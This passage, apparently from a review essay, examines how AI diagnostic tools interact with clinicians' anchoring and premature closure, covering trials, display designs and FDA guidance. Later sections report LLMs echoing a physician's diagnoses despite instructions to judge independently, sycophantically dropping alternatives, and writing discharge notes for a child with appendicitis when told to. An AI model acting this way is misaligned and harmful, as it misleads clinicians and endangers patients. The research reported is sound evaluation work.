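| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did far better on the same meals. The averages suggest that when the AI was right, people using the forcing designs picked the right ingredient in about 67% of meals, compared with about 72% for those who saw the suggestion at once. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss nearly cancelled the larger gain, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A design that makes doctors generally more skeptical will have the same problem if the AI is usually right.

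The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that writing down an answer works better than a 30-second delay, though it may have been too small to detect a difference.

The evidence that users dislike forcing, a standard argument against it, is weaker than it sounds. Buçinca and colleagues report that the least popular designs reduced overreliance the most. But on a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64) without trusting them significantly less (3.72 against 3.91) or liking them significantly less (3.62 against 3.78). The dislike shows up mainly as a correlation, in which people who liked and trusted their version more did worse when the AI was wrong, and this could simply mean that trusting people follow bad advice.

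People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their rate of fully correct answers (both ingredients) from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Doctors may enjoy effortful thinking more than the average online worker does, but probably not when they are tired after a night shift.

### A trial of both orders

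*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared having the physician give an opinion first with having the AI go first. Nearly all of the 70 physicians worked in internal medicine, and 39 were residents. They had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions.

In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each vignette into the system and read its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed or Google. They listed three diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. Then they pasted the vignette and their answers into the system, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised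 their answers.

The system could also produce a synthesis, a table of every diagnosis with its source (the physician, the AI or both) and a critique. Physicians in the clinician-first group saw it automatically, except in about 10% of cases, when the model left it out. Those in the AI-first group could ask for it. Both groups could then discuss the case with the AI. Two physicians scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

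| Whose answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinician-first physicians, before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Clinician-first physicians, after seeing the AI | 82% |
| AI-first physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favor of clinician-first to 7.6 points in favor of AI-first). Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could have missed a smaller real difference.

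Everett and colleagues describe the 75% as performance with conventional resources, but no group worked without AI from start to finish. The figure comes from the answers clinician-first physicians gave before they saw the AI. The rise from 75% to 82% compares two answers by the same physician to the same case. Physicians had the AI's help with the second answer, but they also had more time and another look at the case. Those who knew they could revise may also have put less effort into their first answer. The comparison of 85% with 75% is between one group's final answers and another group's provisional ones.

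Both comparisons may therefore exaggerate how much the AI helped, though probably not by much. In an earlier trial with the same vignettes, physicians with only conventional resources had a median score of 74%. The trainees reading ECGs also improved little when they took a second look without new information. The comparison between 85% and 82% avoids the problem because both scores are for final answers.

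AI-first physicians did score higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the clinically actionable decisions. The difference was 8.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point out of a possible four. This was one of several secondary outcomes, and the researchers analyzed it with a simpler test than they used for the overall score, one that didn't adjust for the mix of cases or for several answers coming from the same physician. The advantage may be real, and it concerns the decisions that matter most to a patient, but another trial should confirm it before anyone designs a hospital system around it.

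The clinician-first group's earlier answers also show what the AI changed. Scores on the actionable decisions rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%), and nearly all the drops were a single point. The same comparison can't be made for the AI-first group, because those physicians didn't record an answer before seeing the AI's. Some of them may have given up a diagnosis they would have reached alone. Physicians probably didn't notice these losses, since 96% of the AI-first group and 97% of the clinician-first group said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their differential diagnosis.

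### When the AI has read the doctor's list

The model had instructions to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answers. During the sessions, the researchers began to suspect that it wasn't doing so, so they checked 58 encounters from two of the vignettes, half from each group. They looked in the AI's supposedly independent analysis for the three diagnoses that clinician-first physicians had listed.

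All three appeared in the model's output in 14 of 29 clinician-first encounters (48%), where the model had received the list, and in one of 29 AI-first encounters (3%), where it hadn't. The recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% of clinician-first encounters and 24% of AI-first encounters.

The 3% estimates how often the AI would match a physician's whole list without having seen it, since the researchers used lists from clinician-first physicians for both figures. It doesn't measure how closely AI-first physicians followed the AI. The check was exploratory, and Everett and colleagues used another LLM to determine whether two phrases meant the same thing. Still, a 14-to-one gap is hard to explain unless the model was using the physicians' lists.

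The model gave five diagnoses, so it could repeat all three of the doctor's and still add two. If the woman's doctor typed "heart failure, pneumonia, bronchitis", the AI might return those three and list pulmonary embolism fourth. The doctor would see the missing diagnosis, but below three that seemed to confirm the doctor's own.

In this trial, therefore, only the party that went first, whether physician or AI, gave an independent opinion. This makes the 8.9-point advantage of AI-first harder to interpret. AI-first physicians may have done better because they read a good list early, or because the AI wrote a better list when it hadn't seen a physician's opinion. The AI-alone score of 87% can't show which explanation is right, because it comes only from AI-first cases.

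### When the AI becomes unreliable

Everett and colleagues tested the two orders with an AI that scored higher than the physicians did alone, a condition that favors AI-first. Clinician-first should be more useful when the AI is often wrong. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants in Germany, 18 of them final-year medical students.

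The participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but had set its answers to be right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The other half heard the sound and answered before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

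Whether the clinician or the AI answered first made no detectable difference to overall accuracy (p = 0.716). Across both groups, average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. On those last ten, where an independent answer should have helped most, the clinician-first group scored 52.1% and the AI-first group 64.6%. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that answering first protected participants.

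Once the AI became unreliable, the clinician-first participants' final answers were worse than their first ones, so they must have been giving up correct answers after seeing the AI disagree. They also became less confident in their unaided answers, even though these stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterward that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

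Writing down an answer first evidently does little for someone who trusts the AI more than their own judgment. But the heart sound task gave participants almost no basis for disputing the AI's answer. The AI labeled sounds "normal" or "abnormal" without a reason, and participants could only listen again. If an AI suggests that the woman has a clot, her doctor can examine her legs. The AI's drop from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases is also unlike most real failures, which may be subtler or come and go.

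In a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Brode nevertheless advises clinicians to form an assessment before they consult AI and asks developers to build that opportunity into their software, as Bihorac (2026) reports in *When you work with intelligent machines*. Bihorac, a physician who teaches about AI in medicine, contrasts this advice with the heart sound experiment and considers the question of patient safety still open.

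There are other good reasons to follow Brode's advice and ask doctors to go first, particularly during training. Schlicker and colleagues think that requiring an independent assessment may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, although it takes more time. It also lets a hospital count the cases in which AI made a doctor's answer worse. Bihorac adds that it lets a teacher hear what a resident would have put together alone. The evidence that going first protects patients from wrong advice is much weaker, and if the 8.9-point result holds up, going first has a drawback when the AI is good.

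### What busy clinicians would accept

Going first also takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinician-first physicians spent an average of 688 seconds on each case and the AI-first group spent 631, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Six clinician-first physicians sometimes departed from the procedure, for instance by pasting in the vignette without their own answers. When they were excluded, the average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became significant. An extra 92 seconds per patient would add about half an hour to the day of a doctor who sees 20 patients.

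Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, asked eye specialists in Denmark about this kind of trade-off. At Aalborg University Hospital, an AI marks signs of diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from high blood sugar) on eye images. The clinicians found the marks efficient but also deceptive, because the software checks only for that disease, not for others such as glaucoma or a tumor. An image without marks can therefore encourage a doctor to stop looking too soon.

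Bach and colleagues built a prototype that added three techniques against anchoring: hearing the patient's story first, justifying the decision and considering the opposite. The six ophthalmologists who tried it recognized that anchoring was dangerous but disagreed about whether the techniques would make them more accurate, and some thought their accuracy had no room to improve. They generally thought the extra steps could keep them focused during the workday, but many worried about slowing down, in a country where 383 ophthalmologists were responsible for nearly 700,000 patients in 2018. The researchers conclude that time pressure limits the appeal of any technique that requires the clinician to enter something.

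The ophthalmologists found both the AI and the extra steps more valuable for complex cases. A hospital could require clinicians to give their opinion first only when a case seems difficult. That compromise would be sensible for retinal images, but it would not cover the woman with heart failure, because her case seems easy.

Six people's opinions of a prototype can't show what a whole department would do, and having clinicians go first may not always be slow. Bach and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fogliato and coworkers in which 19 radiologists either saw an AI's reading with the X-ray or recorded a provisional diagnosis first. Both groups took about the same time. Those who went first found the AI less helpful and agreed with it less often, which is good for patients only if the AI's advice was poor.

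Doctors could also ask for the AI's opinion only when they want it. An on-demand button adds almost no work for a busy doctor, but a doctor who is sure the patient has heart failure has no reason to press it. UCLA Health reports that researchers there list the timing of AI information among five open research questions, with options that include showing it immediately or after an initial review.

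### Recording both opinions before revealing either

Bihorac suggests a design that would keep both opinions independent. A hospital considering a diagnostic tool would give the same case to a physician and the AI, have each record an impression before seeing the other's, and then watch what happens when they disagree.

For the woman with heart failure, the software would send the model her history, vital signs, examination findings and test results, but not her doctor's assessment. It would hide the model's list of possible diagnoses until the doctor had entered a differential diagnosis, then show the two lists side by side. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model received the physician's list with an instruction to ignore it at first. Withholding the list is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model following that instruction.

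Agreement between the doctor and the AI is more informative when they judge independently. In the first section's example, each is wrong 15% of the time. If their errors are fully independent, they are right about 97% of the time when they agree. If the AI repeats the doctor's opinion, their agreement is right only 85% of the time, no better than the doctor alone.

In practice, clinicians and the AI get some of the same cases wrong, so the true benefit is smaller. The melanoma experiment, in which neither the clinicians nor the AI saw the other's first diagnosis, gives some idea of its size. The clinicians were right in 66% of all cases, and in 85% of the cases where the AI had independently reached the same diagnosis. When the two disagreed, the AI was right 71% of the time. A hospital could use numbers like these to decide which cases need a second clinician.

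Knowing that two opinions conflict doesn't tell the doctor which one to follow, though. The heart sound experiment effectively used this design, and accuracy didn't improve. The clinician-first participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and the researchers had fixed the AI's answers in advance, so neither side could influence the other.

None of these experiments tested the design with an LLM that reads a case and proposes a list of diagnoses. A useful trial would have every physician answer first, then randomly assign them to three groups. One group would see the output of a model that had read their answers, another would see the output of a model that had not, and the third would take a second look without any AI. The trial would separate the effect of an independent AI from that of an extra look, which Everett and colleagues couldn't do. It would also have to track what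 physicians do after a disagreement, including whether they look for new evidence or just choose one of the two lists.

Keeping the opinions apart will be harder on a ward than in a vignette. The woman's record contains the nurse's "heart failure" and the order for a diuretic, and a model can infer the working diagnosis from either. Software could hide both from the model, but the model would then lack real information about her treatment. The software could also run the model before the doctor writes any orders, but at that point nobody has recorded the swollen calf. If the doctor never examines her legs, the model will never have that finding. The doctor and the model could then both arrive at heart failure from the same incomplete record, and the doctor would have more reason to trust the agreement because the software had kept the two opinions apart.

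## What the AI should show: an answer, a list, a question or a counterargument

By evening, the record of the woman with heart failure shows that one calf is larger than the other and that her X-ray is fairly clear. Suppose an AI reads both findings and estimates a 10% chance of a clot in her lung. Its designers still have to decide what to show her doctor. The same analysis could produce any of these six screens.

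| Form of output | Text on the doctor's screen |
|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | Most likely diagnosis: acute heart failure. |
| Ranked list | 1. Acute heart failure. 2. Pneumonia. 3. Pulmonary embolism. 4. Heart attack. |
| Dangerous conditions not yet excluded | Pulmonary embolism: no D-dimer or scan on record. Heart attack: one blood test on record, no repeat. |
| Findings the working diagnosis leaves unexplained | Heart failure usually swells both legs, but her right calf is larger than her left. Her X-ray shows little fluid for someone this breathless. |
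| Question | What could make only one calf swell? |
| Argument against the working diagnosis | Heart failure may not be the whole explanation. It doesn't account well for her calf or her X-ray, and a clot would account for both. Oxygen would ease her breathing in either case. |

Showing a single diagnosis helps her least, even though the AI has made no mistake. At 10%, a clot is still much less likely than heart failure, so a program that shows only its leading diagnosis will show "acute heart failure", and the doctor will read that as agreement. A single diagnosis can change the doctor's mind only when it differs from the doctor's first idea.

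A ranked list targets an earlier step, in which the doctor thinks of possible explanations. It can fail because the doctor recognizes the first diagnosis and stops reading. A list of dangerous conditions that nobody has excluded avoids this by sorting them by the harm of missing them, and it targets the decision to stop testing. But the same two or three conditions would appear for nearly every breathless patient, so doctors might order needless scans or learn to skip the list.

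The screen with unexplained findings targets how the doctor weighs evidence, so it would help one who has seen the calf and blamed heart failure for it. But it works only if someone has recorded the calf, and the doctor can always explain a finding away, as an old knee injury, for example. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes a related display, which showed clinicians a patient's unusual features. The experiment compared seven interfaces and collected only five or six decisions per case with each, enough to observe how doctors use such a display but too few to measure its effect on accuracy. Unusual features also aren't the same as unexplained ones, since a very high level of the heart strain hormone might be unusual but heart failure would explain it.

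A question makes the doctor search, either in memory or at the bedside. It fails when the doctor doesn't know the answer.

An argument against heart failure challenges the doctor's confidence in that diagnosis. The risk is that software told to oppose every diagnosis will produce an argument whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. The argument's existence would then have a likelihood ratio of 1. Only the facts in it, such as the larger calf, should change the doctor's estimate, but fluent writing may make the argument more persuasive than those facts justify.

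The software needs the working diagnosis to show unexplained findings or a counterargument, which seems to conflict with hiding the doctor's opinion to keep the AI's independent. The software could first have the model assess the record without the doctor's diagnosis and save the result, and only then compare that result with the diagnosis.

### When the list contains the doctor's own diagnosis

Some good evidence supports showing a list. In three studies by Kostopoulou and coworkers, family doctors made more accurate diagnoses when they saw a list of possibilities at the start of a consultation, and they didn't take significantly longer or order significantly more tests. A follow-up from the same group, *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022), investigated why the lists worked.

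In the first of three online experiments, 194 family doctors in England read about one patient with chest pain and another with breathlessness. For each patient, they gave a diagnosis and rated their certainty. For one of the two, they then saw a list of 18 or 23 diagnoses, which stayed on screen for at least ten seconds. After reading ambiguous new findings, they changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with the list and 47% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some complained that the list was long, distracting and confusing.

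The second experiment used a shorter list of 12 and a new group of 248 doctors. They could ask for up to seven more pieces of information about the patient, which the researchers had written to be neutral. When doctors had seen the list, they rated this information as slightly more supportive of their first diagnosis (5.8 out of 10, against 5.5 without the list). The difference was statistically significant, and the researchers had expected the opposite.

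Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that doctors were looking for their own diagnosis on the list and feeling reassured when they found it. For the third experiment, they recruited more doctors and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. They then compared the doctors in the last two experiments who had started with that diagnosis. These doctors changed their minds in 18.0% of cases with no list, 9.4% with a list that contained their diagnosis, and 18.9% with a list that left it out.

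The gap between 9.4% and 18.9% was significant and fits the idea of reassurance. But the two lists went to separately recruited groups, and the second list had new wording that asked doctors to "also consider" its diagnoses. It's also unclear that doctors should have changed their minds, because the new information was neutral and most of them had started with the most likely diagnosis. The experiments show that a list can make doctors settle more firmly on a diagnosis, but not that it makes them wrong more often.

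For the woman with heart failure, the finding suggests that the AI should list only other diagnoses, under a heading such as "Besides heart failure, consider". This might avoid reassuring her doctor, although leaving out the obvious diagnosis changed no more minds than showing no list.

Timing may partly explain why the earlier lists improved accuracy and the later ones had so little effect. Doctors in the later experiments had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the list, and Kourtidis and colleagues think this may have made them less willing to change their minds. In the earlier studies the list came first, and doctors could ask for much more information afterward. In notes from simulated consultations with actors, doctors without a list recorded mostly observations related to their final diagnosis, while doctors with a list also recorded others. If lists help by widening what doctors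 look for, the evening is probably too late to show one, and the doctor should see it at the beginning, while still deciding whether to look at the woman's legs.

The doctors' initial certainty predicted their behavior much better than the lists did. Those who were more certain asked for less information and changed their diagnosis less often. On average, the doctors rated their certainty at only about 6 out of 10, so the experiments provide little evidence about doctors who are sure of their diagnosis.

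### Questions without answers

In a preprint that Bihorac describes, Fan and colleagues (2026) randomized 496 fourth-year medical students in China to work with an AI that would give them answers, an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning, or no AI. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, the students tried to diagnose one difficult case on their own. Of those who had started with the questioning AI, 24.6% got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers from the start and 9% of those who had no AI.

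The result is encouraging for questions, but the analysis covers only 389 of the 496 students. If less motivated students were more likely to give up on the AI that demanded more effort, the remaining students in that group would have scored higher for that reason alone. A single test case is also a weak measure of diagnostic skill, because the result may depend on what the students knew about one disease. Even in the best group, three-quarters of the students got the case wrong.

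Bihorac was struck by the 9%. Students left alone with hard cases did not learn more than students given answers on request. The gap between 9% and 14.4% is small enough to be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that AI answers are worse for learners than no help.

The test also measured what students could do later without the AI. The woman's doctor can use the AI now, so the relevant comparison for her care is how many clots doctors find while using each tool. Students could learn more from an AI that asks questions even if doctors find fewer clots while using it.

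How researchers score such experiments also matters. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyzes a study by Cabitza and Vicente in which 289 medical students received AI advice alone, advice with a confidence rating, or feedback after each case on whether they and the AI had been right. Cabitza and Vicente concluded that the form of support affected what students learned. But the correct answer to every case in the key test was "positive", so students who had only become more likely to answer "positive" would appear to have learned something. Similarly, if every patient in a trial of second looks had a missed clot, a tool that made doctors suspect a clot in everyone would score best.

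### Arguments against the working diagnosis

Psychologists have often found that people become less overconfident when they think of reasons they might be wrong. Kourtidis and colleagues cite studies in which this technique, known as considering the opposite, also reduced anchoring and confirmation bias. But it was one of the four SLOW prompts, which didn't improve diagnosis. Unlike a bare prompt, an AI could write out the reasons a particular patient's diagnosis might be wrong.

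*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reproduces one version, a set of instructions that requires an AI assistant to rank the possible diagnoses and give justifications and opposing evidence for each. For the woman, the assistant would list the larger calf and the fairly clear X-ray as evidence against heart failure. It would also have to look for evidence against a clot, such as her known heart disease, which offers another explanation for her breathlessness. This is fairer than arguing only against the doctor's choice. It also saves time, because the AI does most of the work that guided reflection demands of the doctor, although doing that work may be part of what makes reflection useful.

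The AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues could also write a critique, but both groups had access to it, so the trial can't show what the critique contributed.

Wrong AI explanations can hurt diagnosis more than correct ones help. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomized 111 novice medical students and found that misleading AI explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. If counterarguments have similar effects, a persuasive case against a correct diagnosis might lower accuracy more than a sound case against a wrong one raises it. Experienced doctors may be harder to mislead because they have more knowledge to test an argument against.

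Experience seems to affect whether clinicians challenge an AI's output. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) gave 16 kidney specialists and obstetric clinicians AICare, a system that plots how a patient's risk has changed from visit to visit, lists the factors behind the current estimate and adds a short written recommendation. Senior clinicians examined the underlying data to challenge the AI's reasoning and took slightly longer. Junior clinicians interacted with the system less and used it mainly to organize their own analysis.

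The 16 clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence with AICare, but their accuracy stayed about the same. The sample is too small to rule out a modest change in accuracy. Still, the extra confidence is a reason for caution in a tool meant to prevent premature closure.

### Helping doctors reason or giving them the answer

In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) call "decision support" a misnomer for most current AI systems. In their view, these systems present ready-made conclusions that compete with the doctor's judgment, and support the doctor only by explaining those conclusions afterward. They warn that this can reinforce anchoring and premature closure, and would prefer tools that help doctors reason under uncertainty instead.

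They give the example of two patients with identical measurements at one moment, one recovering and the other getting worse. A model given only those measurements makes the same prediction for both, but a doctor needs to know which way each is heading. For the woman with heart failure, the software would chart how much oxygen she has needed since the first dose of diuretic. If she has shed fluid and still needs as much oxygen as before, the chart gives the doctor a reason to doubt the diagnosis without the software offering an opinion.

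Sokol and colleagues' case depends partly on the disputed premise that most diagnostic errors don't stem from a lack of medical knowledge. If Norman and Mamede are right that missing knowledge is the main problem, a tool that only supports the doctor's reasoning leaves out what the doctor needs most. The Sokol article is also a research proposal and reports no trial in which such a tool outperformed one that gives answers.

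The argument against withholding an accurate answer is that doing so harms patients. In the melanoma experiment, clinicians changed about three times as many diagnoses from wrong to right after correct advice as from right to wrong after incorrect advice. A tool that only asked whether they were sure seems unlikely to have prompted as many corrections, given how little the trainees gained from rechecking their ECGs.

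A randomized study of treatment decisions also supports giving doctors access to answers. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports on 101 attending physicians who worked through cases that generalists had sent to specialists for advice. Each worked with no AI, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and with any resource they liked. They performed better in both conditions that allowed AI. Some physicians didn't use the AI when they had it, and the gap between users and nonusers was even larger. That gap is weaker evidence, since physicians who chose to use the AI may have differed in other ways.

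Access to an LLM may help more with treatment than with diagnosis. *AI as Teammate* (2026) contrasts two trials by Goh and colleagues. In the first, physicians with an LLM did not diagnose significantly better than those with ordinary resources. In the second, physicians with an LLM made better decisions about managing patients and spent more time per case. *AI as Teammate* suggests that a diagnosis with one correct answer encourages doctors to rely on the LLM for the answer, while a treatment decision makes them weigh its output against the patient's circumstances. This is plausible, but scores and times don't show how the physicians were thinking, and the model or the cases could also explain the difference.

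On a ward, the AI could reconcile the two positions by asking a question first and giving the answer soon after. The doctor would see "What could make only one calf swell?" and, after typing a reply or waiting half a minute, "pulmonary embolism" with the test that would confirm it or rule it out. This lets the doctor recall the answer, or learn it if they didn't know it, with almost no delay for the woman. The answer could wait much longer for a student working on an imaginary patient. For students, Bihorac would also choose a tutor that asks about the finding they passed over.

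### What happens to skill

Critics of AI that gives answers also worry that doctors who use it may become less able to work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. It covers four Polish centers that had introduced AI to mark suspected polyps on the video during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

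A fall of 6 percentage points would matter to patients if the AI caused it, but the study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload over those months could explain some or all of the decline. Spotting a polyp on a screen is also a visual skill that may fade differently from the habit of thinking of a second diagnosis. The Polish doctors didn't use an AI that asked questions, so the study can't show whether one would have preserved their skill.

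Early-career doctors, who have the most skill still to build, seem to rely on AI the most. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) describes a study in *JAMA* of 952,008 US clinicians who used the medical AI platform OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Relative to their share of the workforce, physicians within ten years of graduation used it most, followed by residents and fellows. Three of the study's authors work for the company. The study covers how clinicians used the platform, but not what happened to their skills or their patients.

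It also complicates the choice among the six screens. A third of the physicians' questions were about treatment and management, and fewer than one in seven were about diagnosis. The woman's doctor, who is sure of heart failure, would probably ask how much diuretic to give. An accurate answer about the dose assumes the diagnosis is correct. The most useful output might be one line below the dose, pointing out that heart failure doesn't usually make only one calf swell.

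### How US rules steer the design

In the United States, the form of the output can determine whether software counts as a medical device, subject to oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency interprets a 2016 law that exempts software for health professionals if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as an ECG tracing. It must work from ordinary medical information, offer recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and let the professional independently review the basis for them, so that the professional doesn't rely mainly on the software. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it describes how the agency intends to act.

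Under the third criterion, the FDA accepts a list of diagnostic options, including one in order of priority, but not a specific diagnosis. In the 2022 version of its guidance, the FDA linked this rule to automation bias, reasoning that people are more likely to defer to a single answer than to a list. The law firm Sidley (2022) objected that all decision support involves automation, so Congress can't have meant automation bias to disqualify it. The firm also argued that adding unlikely options to a list could do more harm than good when one diagnosis is by far the most likely. The doctors who found a list of 18 or 23 diagnoses distracting give the second objection some support.

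In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position. A single diagnosis still fails the third criterion, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. In one of its examples, software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency doesn't say how developers should judge whether a single recommendation is clinically appropriate.

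That gap is serious when the aim is to prevent premature closure. When the woman arrives, the chance of a clot is between 1% and 5%. A developer might call that highly improbable and show only "acute heart failure". A better criterion would be whether any alternative is dangerous enough to justify a check.

The guidance now discusses automation bias under the fourth criterion, on independent review. The FDA describes two kinds of error, following incorrect advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. It considers the bias stronger when doctors must act urgently, because they have less time to consider other information. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) observes that the agency supports this concern with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The trials by Jabbour and by Qazi and colleagues would be more relevant, since they show flawed AI advice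 misleading clinicians, although neither compared a single answer with a list.

In the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) classify software as a device if it analyzes a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. An evening warning that the woman with heart failure may have a clot would almost certainly fall into the same category. A developer may still build it but would face FDA oversight, which can include review before sale. A company that wants to avoid this oversight has a reason to offer a list that the doctor can consult at leisure, even if a specific and timely warning would help the patient more.

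The FDA guidance also recommends that software show what is unknown about a patient, including missing or unexpected data, and put the information most relevant to the decision first to avoid overload. "No D-dimer or scan on record" would fit that advice, as would "no leg examination on record" earlier in the day, before anyone had compared her calves. Under the rule on images, software that analyzes the woman's chest X-ray itself is a device, but software that reads the radiologist's report may not be. An exempt tool could therefore use the finding that her lungs held less fluid than expected only if the radiologist had written it down.

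## When the model itself settles too early or echoes the clinician

All six screens described above depend on an AI that has read the calf and X-ray findings and still considers a clot possible. A model that has already settled on heart failure will offer no alternative and no argument against that diagnosis. Its agreement will give the woman's doctor false confirmation.

A model can settle on a diagnosis too early in several ways. It may commit on too little information, for example by reading "74-year-old with heart failure, short of breath" and recommending a diuretic without asking about her legs. It may have every finding but be misled by an early cue, such as the nurse's note, and attribute her larger calf to heart failure. Or it may list a clot as a possibility, then drop it when the doctor types "I think this is just her heart failure". Researchers call this last behavior sycophancy,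 which means agreeing with a user's stated view whether or not it is right.

These failures all look the same to the doctor, who reads "acute heart failure" each time. Researchers can tell them apart by changing how much information the model gets, which findings come first, or what the user claims to believe. They also need different remedies, since hiding the doctor's opinion won't help a model that never asked about the patient's legs.

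### Committing on too little information

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1. They took 990 multiple-choice questions from MedQA (based on US licensing exams) and AfriMed-QA (from African medical schools), deleted the correct option from half of them, and told the models they could abstain if no option was appropriate. They also used 861 open questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, and 191 adversarial questions that physicians had designed to provoke an unsafe answer.

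| Test | Wrong commitments, ordinary instructions | Wrong commitments, safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, correct option removed | 55–81% | 29–65% |
| AfriMed-QA, correct option removed | 53–82% | 34–66% |
| Open questions | 21–45% | 16–38% |
| Adversarial questions | 59–91% | 51–82% |

(Each range runs from the best of the five models to the worst.)

On average, the models answered inappropriately on 30% of the open questions and 78% of the adversarial ones. The safety instructions told the models to abstain unless highly confident or, for open questions, to admit uncertainty and send urgent cases for immediate care. The instructions helped every model on every test, but only partly. Grok 3 improved the most on the exam questions but also got fewer of the unaltered ones right. The other four models lost only about one percentage point on the unaltered questions.

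Handler and colleagues call all of these failures premature closure, which they define as committing to an answer, recommendation or guidance when the model should have asked for more information, abstained, escalated or refused. This definition is much broader than the clinical one. In one example, a patient described recurrent hand tremors, and Grok 3 replied with a detailed differential diagnosis and some interim advice. They count this as premature closure because the model should have asked for more information first. If a doctor listed many possible causes of a tremor, that would normally be the opposite fault, if it were a fault at all.

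The adversarial questions also measure whether a model follows a dangerous instruction despite having the right diagnosis. One question described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write discharge notes with oral antibiotics. Some models named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis and wrote the notes anyway.

The exam questions are more like the woman's case. A model that picks the best of four wrong options is like the Berlin students whose list of 17 causes lacked the right one. But exam questions normally have a correct option, and a model may have learned to answer as if there always is one, so the rates of 55% to 82% probably overstate how often it would commit to a wrong diagnosis if it could name any disease.

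Perhaps the most useful result comes from open questions that left out information the model needed. When these questions contained no sign of danger, models answered without asking for more in 81% of cases on average. When they described something potentially urgent, models failed to escalate in only 19%. Models seem to respond much better to alarming words than to missing facts. Breathlessness at 74 is alarming, so a model would probably tell the woman to go to hospital. But she is already there, and she needs someone to notice that nobody has compared her calves.

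LLMs graded the open answers, and the main grader, GPT-5.4, was one of the models being tested. It had the lowest failure rate on the 861 questions by its own grading. But it rated Claude Opus 4.7 safer on the adversarial questions, so bias toward its own answers can't explain the whole pattern.

### Following the first cue

Researchers can test whether an early finding misleads a model by keeping the patient the same and changing how the consultation opens. Kesmen and colleagues did this in their benchmark of patients with several conditions. One model played the doctor and another played the patient. The doctor model could ask up to 20 questions before listing all its diagnoses.

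In one experiment, each patient had two equally severe conditions. The researchers ran each consultation twice, opening with findings from a different condition each time. GPT-5.6 identified the opening condition about twice as often as the other one. Since each condition came first once, the gap can't come from one being easier to recognize. The most common final answer included the opening condition and left out the other, although the model was instructed not to stop at one diagnosis. The woman's case has the same problem, because every account of it opens with her heart failure and the clot is the second condition.

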